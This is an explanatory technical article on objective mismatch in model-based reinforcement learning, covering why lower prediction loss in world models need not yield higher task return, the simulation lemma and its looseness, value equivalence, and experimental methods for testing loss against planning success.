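# Objective mismatch between prediction loss and task return, and the use of learned predictors to evaluate agents

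## Prediction loss, task return and the gap between them

Objective mismatch arises in machine learning when engineers train a model to make accurate predictions and then use it for something else, such as steering a robot or judging how good a robot's control software is. Training reduces the prediction loss, which measures how far the predictions fall from the data, but the engineers ultimately want a high task return, which measures how well the robot does its job. The two often improve together, but a model can also become a better predictor while the robot it steers gets no better or gets worse.

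The term "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to decide what to do. The same problem occurs in driving simulators, video models of robots, the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training, and the loss figures laboratories use to track their language models.

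### The basic terms

The cart-pole, a standard test problem, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A cart with a pole hinged on top runs along a short track, and a motor pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling.

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the cart, the pole, the track and gravity. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, such as "push towards the side the pole leans to". Each step brings a reward, say one point if the pole is still up. The return is the total reward over a run, so a policy that keeps the pole up for 150 steps earns 150. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, three points in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Murphy (2025),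 in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. It is high when the pole is nearly upright and close to zero when the pole has tipped too far to recover.

A world model predicts what happens next given the agent's actions. For the cart-pole, it takes the present state and a push, and outputs the state a fraction of a second later. Repeatedly feeding its output back in, with a policy choosing the pushes, produces a whole simulated run, called a rollout. The term "world model" is now used much more widely. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object called world models, including video generators. They distinguish a broad sense, which covers any model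 that predicts or generates future states, from a narrow one, in which the model must predict what would happen if the agent took particular actions. Decision-making requires the narrow kind because it involves comparing actions.

Engineers commonly train predictive models with one of two losses, mean squared error or negative log-likelihood, and neither includes the reward. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. If a model predicts pole angles of 2 and 5 degrees and the true angles are 3 and 5, the mean squared error is (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5. Log-likelihood suits models that output probabilities. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what then happened. If the pole falls left, a model that gave that outcome a probability of 80 per cent scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and a model that gave it 10 per cent scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. Higher scores are better, so engineers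 minimise the negative of the log-likelihood. For bell-curve forecasts of fixed width, the two losses favour the same parameters.

### What people do with a predictor

One use of a world model is planning at the moment of decision. In model-predictive control, the planner runs many candidate sequences of actions through the world model and adds up the predicted rewards for each. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied a planner of this kind on PushT, a simulated block-pushing task. They trained a released world model for five more passes through the data. The first pass cut one-step prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. Over the next four passes, the error fell by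 another 11 per cent, while success ended at 94.7 per cent, a change too small for their tests to detect.

Planning at every step is slow, and an agent can instead learn a policy from simulated experience. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained this way to play the video game Minecraft. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training has several stages. First, a world model learns from recordings of play. The researchers then add outputs that imitate the recorded actions and predict the recorded rewards. Finally, the policy practises on rollouts from the world model, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards higher predicted reward. In this last stage, every reward and every frame after the opening ones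 is a prediction, so no feedback from the real game can correct mistakes.

A learned predictor can also replace real trials when evaluating an agent. Running hundreds of trials on robot hardware takes time, and some safety tests are too dangerous to carry out. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, therefore ran eight robot policies inside a video generator that they had tuned on robot data. People judged whether each simulated run succeeded, and the team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones.

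These uses require different things of a world model, which is why Yu and colleagues find a single all-purpose score hard to defend. A planner needs predictions that respond correctly to a change of action and stay accurate over a long horizon. A policy trained in the model will drift towards behaviour whose return the model overestimates, so a few such errors can matter more than the average error. Someone comparing policies needs the model to rank them correctly, and perhaps to predict their success rates accurately too.

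### Two forecasts for two routes

A simple example shows that lower prediction loss does not always lead to better performance. A driver must choose between two routes and has two forecasts of their travel costs.

| | First route | Second route | Mean squared error | Driver takes | Driver pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 11 | | | |
| Forecast A | 12 | 11.5 | 2.1 | second route | 11 |
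| Forecast B | 20 | 30 | 230.5 | first route | 10 |

Forecast A has less than a hundredth of forecast B's error, and it sends the driver down the worse road.

The driver picks the route with the lower forecast. Write e₁ and e₂ for the errors on the two routes. The choice is correct whenever 10 + e₁ < 11 + e₂, or equivalently e₁ − e₂ < 1. Forecast A errs by 2 and 0.5, and the difference of 1.5 exceeds 1, so the order reverses. Forecast B has much larger errors, 10 and 19, but their difference is −9, so the order stays correct and the gap between the routes widens. Mean squared error squares each error separately and discards its sign, so it cannot show whether the errors reverse the order.

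The loss can still be informative. A forecast with a mean squared error below 0.25 must rank these two routes correctly, because the smallest errors that would reverse them are half a unit on each route, in opposite directions. Above 0.25, the loss alone is not enough to tell whether the ranking is correct.

Which forecast is better depends on what it is used for. If the driver could also take a train that costs 15, forecast B would lead them to take it, which is 5 worse than the best choice, while forecast A would still lead to a choice only 1 worse than the best. Someone who wanted to know the cost of the first route, rather than whether to take it, would be off by 10 with B and by 2 with A.

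Prediction loss and task return can also diverge in full-sized systems. *DRILL* (2026) trains a world model to increase the return of the robot policy that learns from it, rather than to predict pixels accurately. In tests across five simulators, the robots succeeded more often even though the model's pixel error was higher.

### Two optimisation problems

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name. They wrote the usual recipe as two separate optimisations. The first fits the model's parameters θ to recorded transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′:

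Training: choose θ to maximise Σᵢ log p(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ; θ)

The second holds the fitted model fixed and searches for actions that earn the most reward r according to it:

Control: choose the actions aₜ, aₜ₊₁, … to maximise E[Σᵢ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]

The agent acts, records new transitions, refits the model and repeats. Reward does not appear in the model-fitting problem, and the control problem cannot change the model's parameters θ. So nothing in the loop identifies which model errors reduce reward. In experiments on two simulated tasks, Lambert and colleagues found that likelihood did not always track reward, and they considered the separation between model fitting and control the root cause.

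Murphy gives the example of a model of limited size that learns to predict camera images. It may use its capacity on the background, because there are many background pixels and predicting them correctly lowers the squared error most. The small moving object that the agent has to catch barely affects the loss. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare objective mismatch to software testing. Engineers of automated vehicles typically build the module that forecasts other road users' movements separately from the module that controls the car, and a module that passes its unit test may still fail the integration test.

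### Older roots in control engineering

Control engineers had met the problem decades earlier in system identification, which builds models of physical systems from measured inputs and outputs. According to Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, from 1965 to the late 1980s they habitually kept modelling and control design separate, identifying the best model they could and then designing a controller as if the model were the true system. This is fine if the model is exact, since an exact model is the best one for every application, but Gevers argues that the quality of an approximate model should depend on its intended use.

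His example is a system with transfer function 1/(s + 1) and a model of it with transfer function 1/s. The system behaves like a heated room that leaks warmth, dy/dt = −y + u, and the model like a room with perfect insulation, dy/dt = u, where y is the departure from the target temperature and u is the heating or cooling. With the heating held at u = 1, the real room levels off at y = 1 while the modelled room warms without limit, so the model predicts very badly. With a strong thermostat, u = −100y, the real room returns to its target at a rate of 101 and the modelled one at a rate of 100, so an engineer who designed the thermostat using the wrong model would hardly notice the error. With a weak thermostat, u = −0.1y, the rates are 1.1 and 0.1, and the model is badly wrong again.

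This is circular, because whether the model is good enough depends on the controller that engineers want to design with it. Engineers commonly responded by identifying a model from data gathered under the current controller, using it to design a better controller, and then repeating the process with new data. Gevers reports in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (2001) that industry adopted such schemes within months, although theory had shown that they do not in general converge to the best achievable controller.

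In *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) call a model class misspecified when none of its members can match the true dynamics. They point out that even unlimited data and computation then do not guarantee that the most accurate member yields the best policy. In their cart-pole experiment, the model class was the textbook equations with three adjustable numbers (two masses and a length), and they added a downward wind that those equations leave out. They fitted the numbers either by maximum likelihood or by adjusting them to raise the estimated return of the resulting policy, which they calculated by stitching together recorded transitions. Without wind, the likelihood fit earned an average return of 449 and the return-based fit earned 457. At a wind strength of 0.3, the likelihood fit earned 43 and the return-based fit earned 385,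 compared with 413 for a planner that knew the true dynamics.

They repeated the comparison on hardware, replacing the pole with a thin plate in a channel of flowing water and fitting the models to about 45 minutes of recordings from poor controllers. The controller based on the likelihood fit kept the plate upright for 0.8 seconds on average, while the one based on the return-based fit kept it upright for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials. Both fits used the same equations and recordings, so only the fitting criterion can account for the difference.

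### When an agent collects its own data

Although misspecification is so damaging, the habit of fitting a model first and designing the controller later survived, partly because classical system identification assumes favourable conditions. As Lambert and colleagues describe them, engineers design experiments that take the system through all its states and actions, and they have practically unlimited data. Under these conditions, they get one model that is accurate everywhere and serves any task, so the choice of loss matters little.

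A reinforcement-learning agent gives up these conditions by design. The main reason to learn a model is to reduce the number of real trials, so data are scarce. The agent also gathers its data while pursuing its goal. Once a cart-pole policy works, nearly every new record shows an almost upright pole near the middle of the track, so the model learns that region well and the rest poorly. The planner, however, searches over action sequences that may lead anywhere, including to states with almost no data. The average error over the recorded data doesn't measure how bad the predictions are in those states. It also isn't a consistent measure over time, because each new policy changes the mixture of states in the data.

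Even when the agent works from a fixed set of recordings, it succeeds less often where coverage is thin. Cheung and He divided the PushT workspace into cells and counted how many recorded block positions fell in each. Before any further training, planning succeeded in 80 per cent of trials that began where recordings were sparse and in all trials that began where they were dense.

A falling prediction loss can therefore mislead an engineer, who has to ask which errors the loss leaves out and whether the agent will run into them. Using a predictor to grade an agent raises the separate question of when to trust its scores, since a model can rank two policies correctly, as forecast B did with the routes, and still be far off in estimating how well either performs.

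## Working out what a loss value guarantees about return

The simulation lemma shows that a low prediction loss limits how far a policy's return in a world model can be from its return in the real environment. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the first version in 2002, in work on how agents should explore. Researchers often cite the lemma to justify training world models by likelihood, but at the high discount factors common in reinforcement learning, the limit is often so loose that it rules out no possible return.

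### The simulation lemma

Wei and colleagues give the lemma in a form that suits models trained by likelihood:

|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ √2 γR/(1 − γ)² · √ε_m + 2√2 γR/(1 − γ)² · √ε_π

The left side is the gap between the expected return of a policy π in the model and in reality. On the right:

- R is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring.
- γ is the discount factor. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, and it equals 100 when γ = 0.99.
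- ε_m is the model error, averaged over the states and actions in the training data. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here means the amount by which the model's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of a perfect model.
- ε_π is the policy shift, the KL divergence between π and the policy that collected the data, taken in the state where the two differ most.

Any fall in the true average loss lowers ε_m by the same amount. But an engineer who sees a loss of 2.3 cannot tell what ε_m is, because some unknown part of the 2.3 comes from randomness that no model could predict.

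With γ = 0.99, R = 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy shift, the argument behind the lemma has three steps. First, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model puts, on average, at most √(0.01/2), or 7.1 per cent, of its probability on the wrong next states. Second, a rollout that has gone wrong continues from the wrong state, so the misplaced probability builds up. The proof allows for this by multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) = 99, which gives 7.0. Third, moving all the probability from states with reward 1 to states with reward −1 would change the return by 200, so the bound is 7.0 × 200 = 1,400.

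The bound is therefore about 1,400. Every return in this problem lies between −100 and 100, so no prediction can be wrong by more than 200, and the bound is too loose to be informative.

The problem is in the second step, where 7.0 means 700 per cent of the probability, which is impossible. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) fix this by tracking the probability on which the model and reality still agree. If each step preserves at least 92.9 per cent of that agreement, then t steps preserve at least 0.929ᵗ of it, which approaches zero but never goes below it. They measure reward from 0 to 1, so the largest possible error is 100. If the model error is at most 0.01 in every state, and not just on average, their bound is 87.5.

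That guarantee is still very weak, and a better proof would not strengthen it. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that their bound is the best possible for a given amount of misplaced probability. The example is like a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and nothing once it has broken. The real machine never breaks, so its discounted return is 100. In the model, it breaks for good with a probability of 1 per cent per step. The model's loss is only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01, yet it predicts a return of about 50, half the true value.

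The policy shift makes matters worse. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, from which Wei and colleagues take the result, bound the gap by switching from π to the data-collecting policy in the real environment, then from the environment to the model, and then back to π inside the model. The change of policy enters twice, which is why its term carries an extra factor of 2. A policy shift of 0.01 adds 2,800 to the bound. (Xu and colleagues have no γ in the numerator of that term, which makes it 1 per cent larger here.)

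### When the bound is informative

The lemma is useful when the horizon is short or the model error is tiny. The following values assume R = 1 and no policy shift.

| Discount γ | Model error ε_m | Bound on the error in return | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 12.7 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 140 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.000001 | 14 | 200 |

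Because of the square root, cutting the bound by a factor of ten requires cutting model error by a factor of 100. At γ = 0.99, the bound rules nothing out until the error falls below about 0.0002. Shortening the task helps much more. Over ten undiscounted steps, the model of the breaking machine predicts a return of 9.56, while the true return is 10.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, while errors in the reward are less severe. In the original lemma, at γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the error in return, because a wrong reward does not change which states the rollout visits.

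The bound doubles when the model is used to choose a policy. Lobel and Parr compare the best policy under the model with the best policy in reality. The model's value estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one, so the return lost by using the chosen policy can be as large as the two errors combined. The model therefore has to be accurate about both policies.

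### Four causes of mismatch

A bound of 1,400 means only that the loss cannot establish that the model is good. Many models with such a bound may still work well. When one fails, the lemma is little help in finding out why. Four things can go wrong, and each needs a different repair.

The model may use its capacity on irrelevant detail, as in Murphy's example of the camera images. Suppose a robot drops parcels into whichever of two chutes is open, and its model must predict both the brightness of the hall and which chute is open. Brightness has a variance of 100 and no bearing on the task. The open chute is coded as +1 or −1, each equally likely, so it has a variance of 1. The model is too small to predict both, and can only give the average for the one it doesn't predict. Its total squared error therefore averages 1 if it predicts brightness perfectly and 100 if it predicts the chute perfectly.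 Training selects the brightness model, which leaves the robot picking the right chute half the time, although the chute model would have let it pick correctly every time.

Rescaling both variables to a variance of 1 would only make them count equally in the loss, which still wouldn't depend on which variable the robot needs. More data would not help either, but a larger model would, because it could predict both.

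Distribution shift can cause failure even in a model with plenty of capacity. Suppose the robot that collected the data turned left 99 per cent of the time, and the model is perfect for left turns but has an error of 1 for right turns. The average error is again 0.01. If a new policy always turns right, the model has an error of 1 at every step. The lemma accounts for this through the policy shift, which is now ln 100 = 4.6, but the policy term alone rises to about 60,000. If the old policy had never turned right, the shift would be infinite.

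One precaution is to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data. Wei and colleagues see two difficulties with this. Engineers often do not know exactly what the old policy was, and in most applications they want to improve on it quickly, which means moving away from it. Collecting data from the states the new policy visits addresses the problem more directly.

Errors can also compound over a rollout, even under the policy that collected the data. A model that overstates a quantity's growth by 1 per cent per step overstates its size by 170 per cent after 100 steps, since 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7. One-step tests miss this because they restart the model from a true state each time. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) distinguishes ordinary one-step error from "hallucinated" one-step error, which is measured on states the model has generated. The hallucinated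 error can give a tighter bound on return in deterministic environments, but this does not hold in general for random ones.

How fast errors compound depends on the controller and the loss as well as the model. In Gevers's heated room, a strong thermostat kept the model's error from growing. Xu and colleagues analysed a model trained to produce transitions that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. This training compares the whole distribution of states the model visits with the real one, and the resulting bound grows in proportion to the effective horizon instead of its square. On all three simulated walking and running tasks they tested, with 20 recorded runs for each and γ = 0.999, this model estimated the return of the data-collecting policy more accurately than a model trained on one-step prediction.

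Finally, a planner can seek out the model's errors. Suppose a model is accurate except at one spot, where it predicts that the robot can pass through a wall. That error hardly affects the average loss, and most policies would never reach the spot. But a planner that searches for the fastest route will find it, because the false shortcut has the highest predicted return. Under ordinary distribution shift, an unfamiliar policy chosen for some other reason would encounter both overestimates and underestimates of return. A planner tends to select plans whose return is overestimated, and this bias grows as it searches harder.

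### Models that are wrong in harmless ways

If some errors matter far more than others, it is natural to ask which errors a planner could safely ignore. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise answer for planners that work with value functions. Such planners repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which estimates the worth of a state from the next reward and the worth of the states that may follow:

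(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, the policy π chooses the action a, and the expectation is over actions and next states s′. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results with either model.

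A model can satisfy this and still be badly wrong. Suppose a robot takes a lift to one of three floors, and its expected returns from those floors are 0, 5 and 10.

| | Floor 1 (worth 0) | Floor 2 (worth 5) | Floor 3 (worth 10) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lift | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Model | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5 |

With a reward of 1 for boarding and γ = 0.9, the model and the real lift both give an update of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The model is value-equivalent to the real lift, but it assigns zero probability to the only outcome that ever occurs. Its negative log-likelihood, the usual training loss, is therefore infinite, which is the worst possible value.

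Any model that sends the lift to floors 1 and 3 with the same probability q, and to floor 2 otherwise, also gives an expected worth of 5. If the declared set includes a second function, under which the floors are worth 0, 0 and 10, the real lift gives 0 and the model gives 10q. For the two to match, q must be zero, which leaves only the true model.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Adding a policy or function to the sets either shrinks the collection of admissible models or leaves it unchanged. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of those already declared leaves it unchanged. For an environment with S states and A actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions leave at most S(SA − mk) free numbers in the transition model. When m reaches the number of actions and k the number of states, no free numbers remain and the model must be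 exact. If the engineer's model class doesn't contain the true model, it then has no admissible model.

They also show that maximum likelihood can miss an available value-equivalent model. In the parcel robot example, the model that predicts the chute supports perfect decisions, but training selects the one that predicts brightness.

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement. A model now only has to give the right value function for each declared policy, and its updates need not match for any other function. This lets the model leave out much more. Even if the engineer declares every possible policy, the model can treat the brightness of the hall in any way, provided that brightness affects no policy's value. Grimm and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment, and that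 declaring only the deterministic policies is enough to guarantee this.

The guarantee depends on the declared set being complete. If the engineer leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it, and the planner will then return a worse one. The definition is also hard to apply in practice because it refers to the true value functions, which the agent has to estimate from data. Researchers have nevertheless built training losses on this idea.

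### The case for likelihood

Maximum likelihood can still be a good choice. If the model class contains the true dynamics and the data cover the states and actions that the policy will reach, then with enough data maximum likelihood recovers the true model there, and the error in return disappears at any discount factor. Joseph and colleagues' results on the cart-pole without wind are consistent with this, since their two fits gave nearly the same return.

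Yu and colleagues state another condition that recorded data must meet, which is that nothing outside the record may have influenced both the choice of action and what happened next. Suppose human drivers brake when they see pedestrians whom the car's camera misses. A model trained on the camera's recordings may learn that braking makes pedestrians appear. It would predict similar recordings well but be wrong about what happens if the car brakes for no reason.

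Training on likelihood also keeps the model usable for new tasks, because the model error in the simulation lemma does not involve the reward. Value equivalence does not guarantee this. If the robot later has to deliver a parcel to floor 2, it will take the lift if it plans with the true lift model, but the model in the table will predict that the lift never stops there.

Wei and colleagues report a further argument from Bayesian reinforcement learning. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every model it considers possible instead of settling on one, and each observed transition raises the probability of the models that predicted it well. This calculation requires the likelihood, and the agent gains nothing by distorting it towards the task. The one-step transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and choose the best policy.

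But the agent must then plan with all the models at once, which is generally intractable. Most agents keep only the best-fitting model, and that can change the decision. Suppose the data leave a 60 per cent chance that a bridge will hold and a 40 per cent chance that it will collapse. Crossing brings 10 if it holds and −100 if it collapses, and staying put brings 0. An agent that plans with only the more probable model will cross. Averaged over both models, crossing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so the agent should stay where it is. The Bayesian argument therefore supports learning by likelihood, but not planning as if the most probable model were true.

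The choice between the two approaches depends mostly on how much the engineer knows in advance. It makes sense for a small model with one fixed task to ignore whatever the task does not need, while a large model that will serve many tasks, some not yet known, benefits more from predicting everything well.

### Declaring the use before measuring

In both the simulation lemma and value equivalence, how good a model is depends on choices such as the horizon, the set of policies or the reward. Yu and colleagues propose that developers state these choices in a "decision contract" before they measure anything. Its main parts are the task family, the policy class, the action interface, the horizon and the use.

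For the cart-pole, a contract might specify that the model will be used to rank policies for keeping the pole upright on a short track over 200 steps, where each policy responds to position, speed and angle by pushing the cart left or right. Each part of the contract affects which measurements matter. The task family determines the rewards, and therefore which errors are harmless. The horizon determines whether a one-step test is close to sufficient. The use determines whether the model must predict the returns accurately or only get their order right.

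The action interface can affect what a test measures. Some world models learn from videos of people without recorded motor commands, so a second model has to infer the actions. Yu and colleagues point out that if a predicted movement fails on the robot, the second model may be at fault, so the test measures the whole pipeline rather than the world model alone.

The policy class is probably the hardest part to declare accurately. A developer can list the policies that exist today, but a planner or a training run will produce new ones, and it will select them partly because the model's errors make them look better than they are. If the cart-pole model will be used to train a controller as well as rank existing ones, the contract has to cover controllers that don't exist yet, and low error on recordings of the old controllers is weak evidence that the model will be accurate on the new ones.

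## Testing whether lower loss brings higher return

A loss value rarely guarantees much about return, so engineers have to test whether a better predictor makes a better agent. In the basic test, they train several versions of a world model, run the same planner with each, and check whether the versions with lower loss earn higher returns. Researchers have reported anything from a close relationship to none, partly because some compared very different models and others compared nearly identical ones.

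### Building a checkpoint ladder

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Checkpoints from one training run share an architecture and a dataset but differ in loss, so they form a ladder along which to compare loss with return. A careful test has six steps:

1. Save a series of checkpoints and measure the loss of each on data kept out of training.
2. Change the loss deliberately, for instance by training for longer, instead of collecting unrelated models that happen to differ in loss.
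3. Run every checkpoint with the same planner on the same test cases.
4. Add a matched control. To test a new training method, train a second copy for just as long without it.
5. Repeat everything with several random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training and evaluation.
6. Correlate loss with return.

The last step gives a correlation between −1 and 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how well two rankings agree. ρ is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

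Models should be compared under the same evaluation protocol, because a change in protocol alone can produce a large difference in success rate. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a small world model that summarises each camera image as an embedding of 192 numbers and predicts the next embedding instead of the next image. The model was tested on TwoRoom, a task in which a dot must reach a goal in an arena divided by a wall with one door. Using the developers' weights, the same planner and the same fifty episodes, Singh measured a success rate of 84 per cent with one way of setting the goals and 8 per cent with another. Two laboratories that set goals differently could therefore report a gap of 76 percentage points between identical models.

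The measured loss can also be wrong. One layer in Singh's network rescaled signals using statistics stored during training, which inflated the reported validation loss by a factor of up to 300. As a result, three training runs seemed to be failing even though their training loss was steady or falling.

Cheung and He trained LeWorldModel for five extra passes with a second objective that pushed the embeddings to reveal the physical state, and one-step error on TwoRoom fell by 92 per cent. In a control copy trained for the same five passes without that objective, the error fell by 93 per cent. The extra training alone could therefore account for the improvement, which they would have credited to the new objective if they had not run the control.

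They also evaluated an unmodified model several times on a cube-moving task, changing only the evaluation seed. Its success rate ranged from 58 to 84 per cent. The largest improvement in the study was 4.9 points, so a comparison based on one seed could easily have hidden it or shown a larger one that wasn't real. They therefore evaluated each version on the same set of seeds and compared the results seed by seed.

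### Thousands of models on two tasks

Lambert and colleagues ran the first study of this kind. They collected 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and compared each model's log-likelihood with the average reward over ten trials using that model.

The relationship between likelihood and reward depended on which of three kinds of data the likelihood was measured on. On recordings of near-optimal runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. The trend was weaker on data that covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on points spread across the whole space. This makes sense if a good controller visits only a small region, because a model's errors elsewhere would lower its likelihood on the spread-out points without affecting a run.

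These models came from ordinary learning runs, in which the amount of data and the quality of the model change together, so the correlations can't show that better likelihood caused the higher reward. Lambert and colleagues therefore also trained cart-pole models and tested the controller after every pass through the data. For models that output probabilities, reward peaked and then declined while validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a worse controller than the one at the reward's peak.

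In their third experiment, they attacked a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The search brought the reward down to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The action sequences planned with the original and altered models looked much the same except around one moment, when a small difference was enough to disrupt control.

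The attack proves that a model can keep its likelihood and lose almost half its reward. It doesn't show how often that happens, since ordinary training doesn't search for harmful changes. The training curves are better evidence on that point, although they cover only the cart-pole, where even a modest network can learn the dynamics well. (Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to give more weight in the loss to states near the best trajectory.)

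### One world model, pass by pass

Cheung and He's experiment on the block-pushing task PushT comes closer to the six-step procedure. Planning success rose by 4.4 points after the first extra pass of training and then hardly changed. They ran the extra training with three seeds, which gave fifteen checkpoints from the first pass onward. Across these checkpoints, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the original model changes it to −0.88, but nearly all of that change comes from the jump at the first pass.

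Success had reached 94 per cent, which left little room for it to rise, so Cheung and He also examined the trials that began where recordings were sparse. The original model succeeded in only 80 per cent of these. Success rose to 89 per cent after one pass but was 87.5 per cent after five, although the prediction error had kept falling. These trials still had room for improvement, but the further drop in error after the first pass did not produce any.

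However, the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The later passes removed about another 8 per cent of the original error, a quarter of what the first pass removed. If success rose with falling error at the same rate as in the first pass, that would have added only about 1 point. Cheung and He estimate that one evaluation of 50 trials cannot resolve differences smaller than 4 to 7 points. Averaging over seeds helps, but a real gain of 1 point could still have gone unnoticed. The result does show that one-step error was no use for choosing among these fifteen checkpoints, but it doesn't establish that the relationship between error and success had disappeared.

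Their results on other tasks are harder to explain away:

| Task | Change in one-step error | Change in success (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | −93% | −0.7 | −4.2 to +3.1 |
| PushT | −40% | +4.9 | +1.1 to +8.9 |
| Cube | −0.3% | +1.1 | −4.7 to +6.7 |

On TwoRoom the original model scored between 82 and 88 per cent, which left room for a gain of more than 10 points, but the interval excludes a gain that large. Cheung and He point out that the same percentage cut in error can mean different things on different tasks, so this table can't show how much return a given cut should bring. But someone who saw only the 93 per cent cut in error would have wrongly expected a better agent.

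### Errors on the numbers the planner uses

Cheung and He did not establish why the extra accuracy did not help. The improvement may have been in parts of the prediction that the planner doesn't use. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this idea in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small artificial world where they could control exactly where the errors occurred.

The agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid, where it has to pick up a key, go through a door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state. Six of them matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six record a colour, a bit that flips at every step and the positions of two wandering objects.

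Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true rules, with separate settings for the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained another seven models from data. They then compared two measures of error. Total error is the average squared error over all twelve numbers. Decision-relevant prediction error uses weights instead:

Decision-relevant error = E[(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²]

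Here s is the true state, ŝ is the predicted state, t runs over the H = 10 steps of a rollout, and j runs over the twelve numbers. The weights wⱼ sum to 1 and are zero for the irrelevant numbers. Wang and colleagues set the other weights by changing one number at a time and recording how much the value function changed. The agent's horizontal position got the largest weight, 0.29, and the state of the door got the smallest, 0.10.

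Suppose one model is off by 0.6 on the colour and another is off by 0.6 on the agent's horizontal position, and both are otherwise perfect. Both have a total error of 0.36/12 = 0.03, but the decision-relevant error is zero for the first and 0.29 × 0.36 ≈ 0.10 for the second.

Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Three of the noise models show the difference most clearly:

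| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The last two differ by 1 per cent in total error and by 60 points in success.

Some of this follows from the experiment's design, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their planner scores a predicted state using only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others cannot change its choices. The figure of −0.25 also depends on the choice of models, because they varied the irrelevant noise widely enough to dominate total error. Among the eight models with no irrelevant noise, success never rises as total error rises. Total error may therefore be a good guide when models differ only in how large their errors are, but it is a poor one when they differ in which numbers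 they predict badly.

Success also does not fall in proportion to the size of the relevant errors. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, so small errors disappear. The success rate stayed at 97 per cent with noise of up to a tenth of a cell per step, but fell below 50 per cent with noise of a third of a cell.

### Where the decision-relevant measure fails

The weights are specific to one task. In a second version of the world, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the run. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour with one that had similar noise on the flipping bit. Both had succeeded in 97 per cent of trials on the first task. On the second, the model with noise on the colour fell to 82 per cent while the other stayed at 97, even though the first had slightly lower total error. Weights calculated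 for the new task correctly identified the weaker model, but the old weight on the colour was zero.

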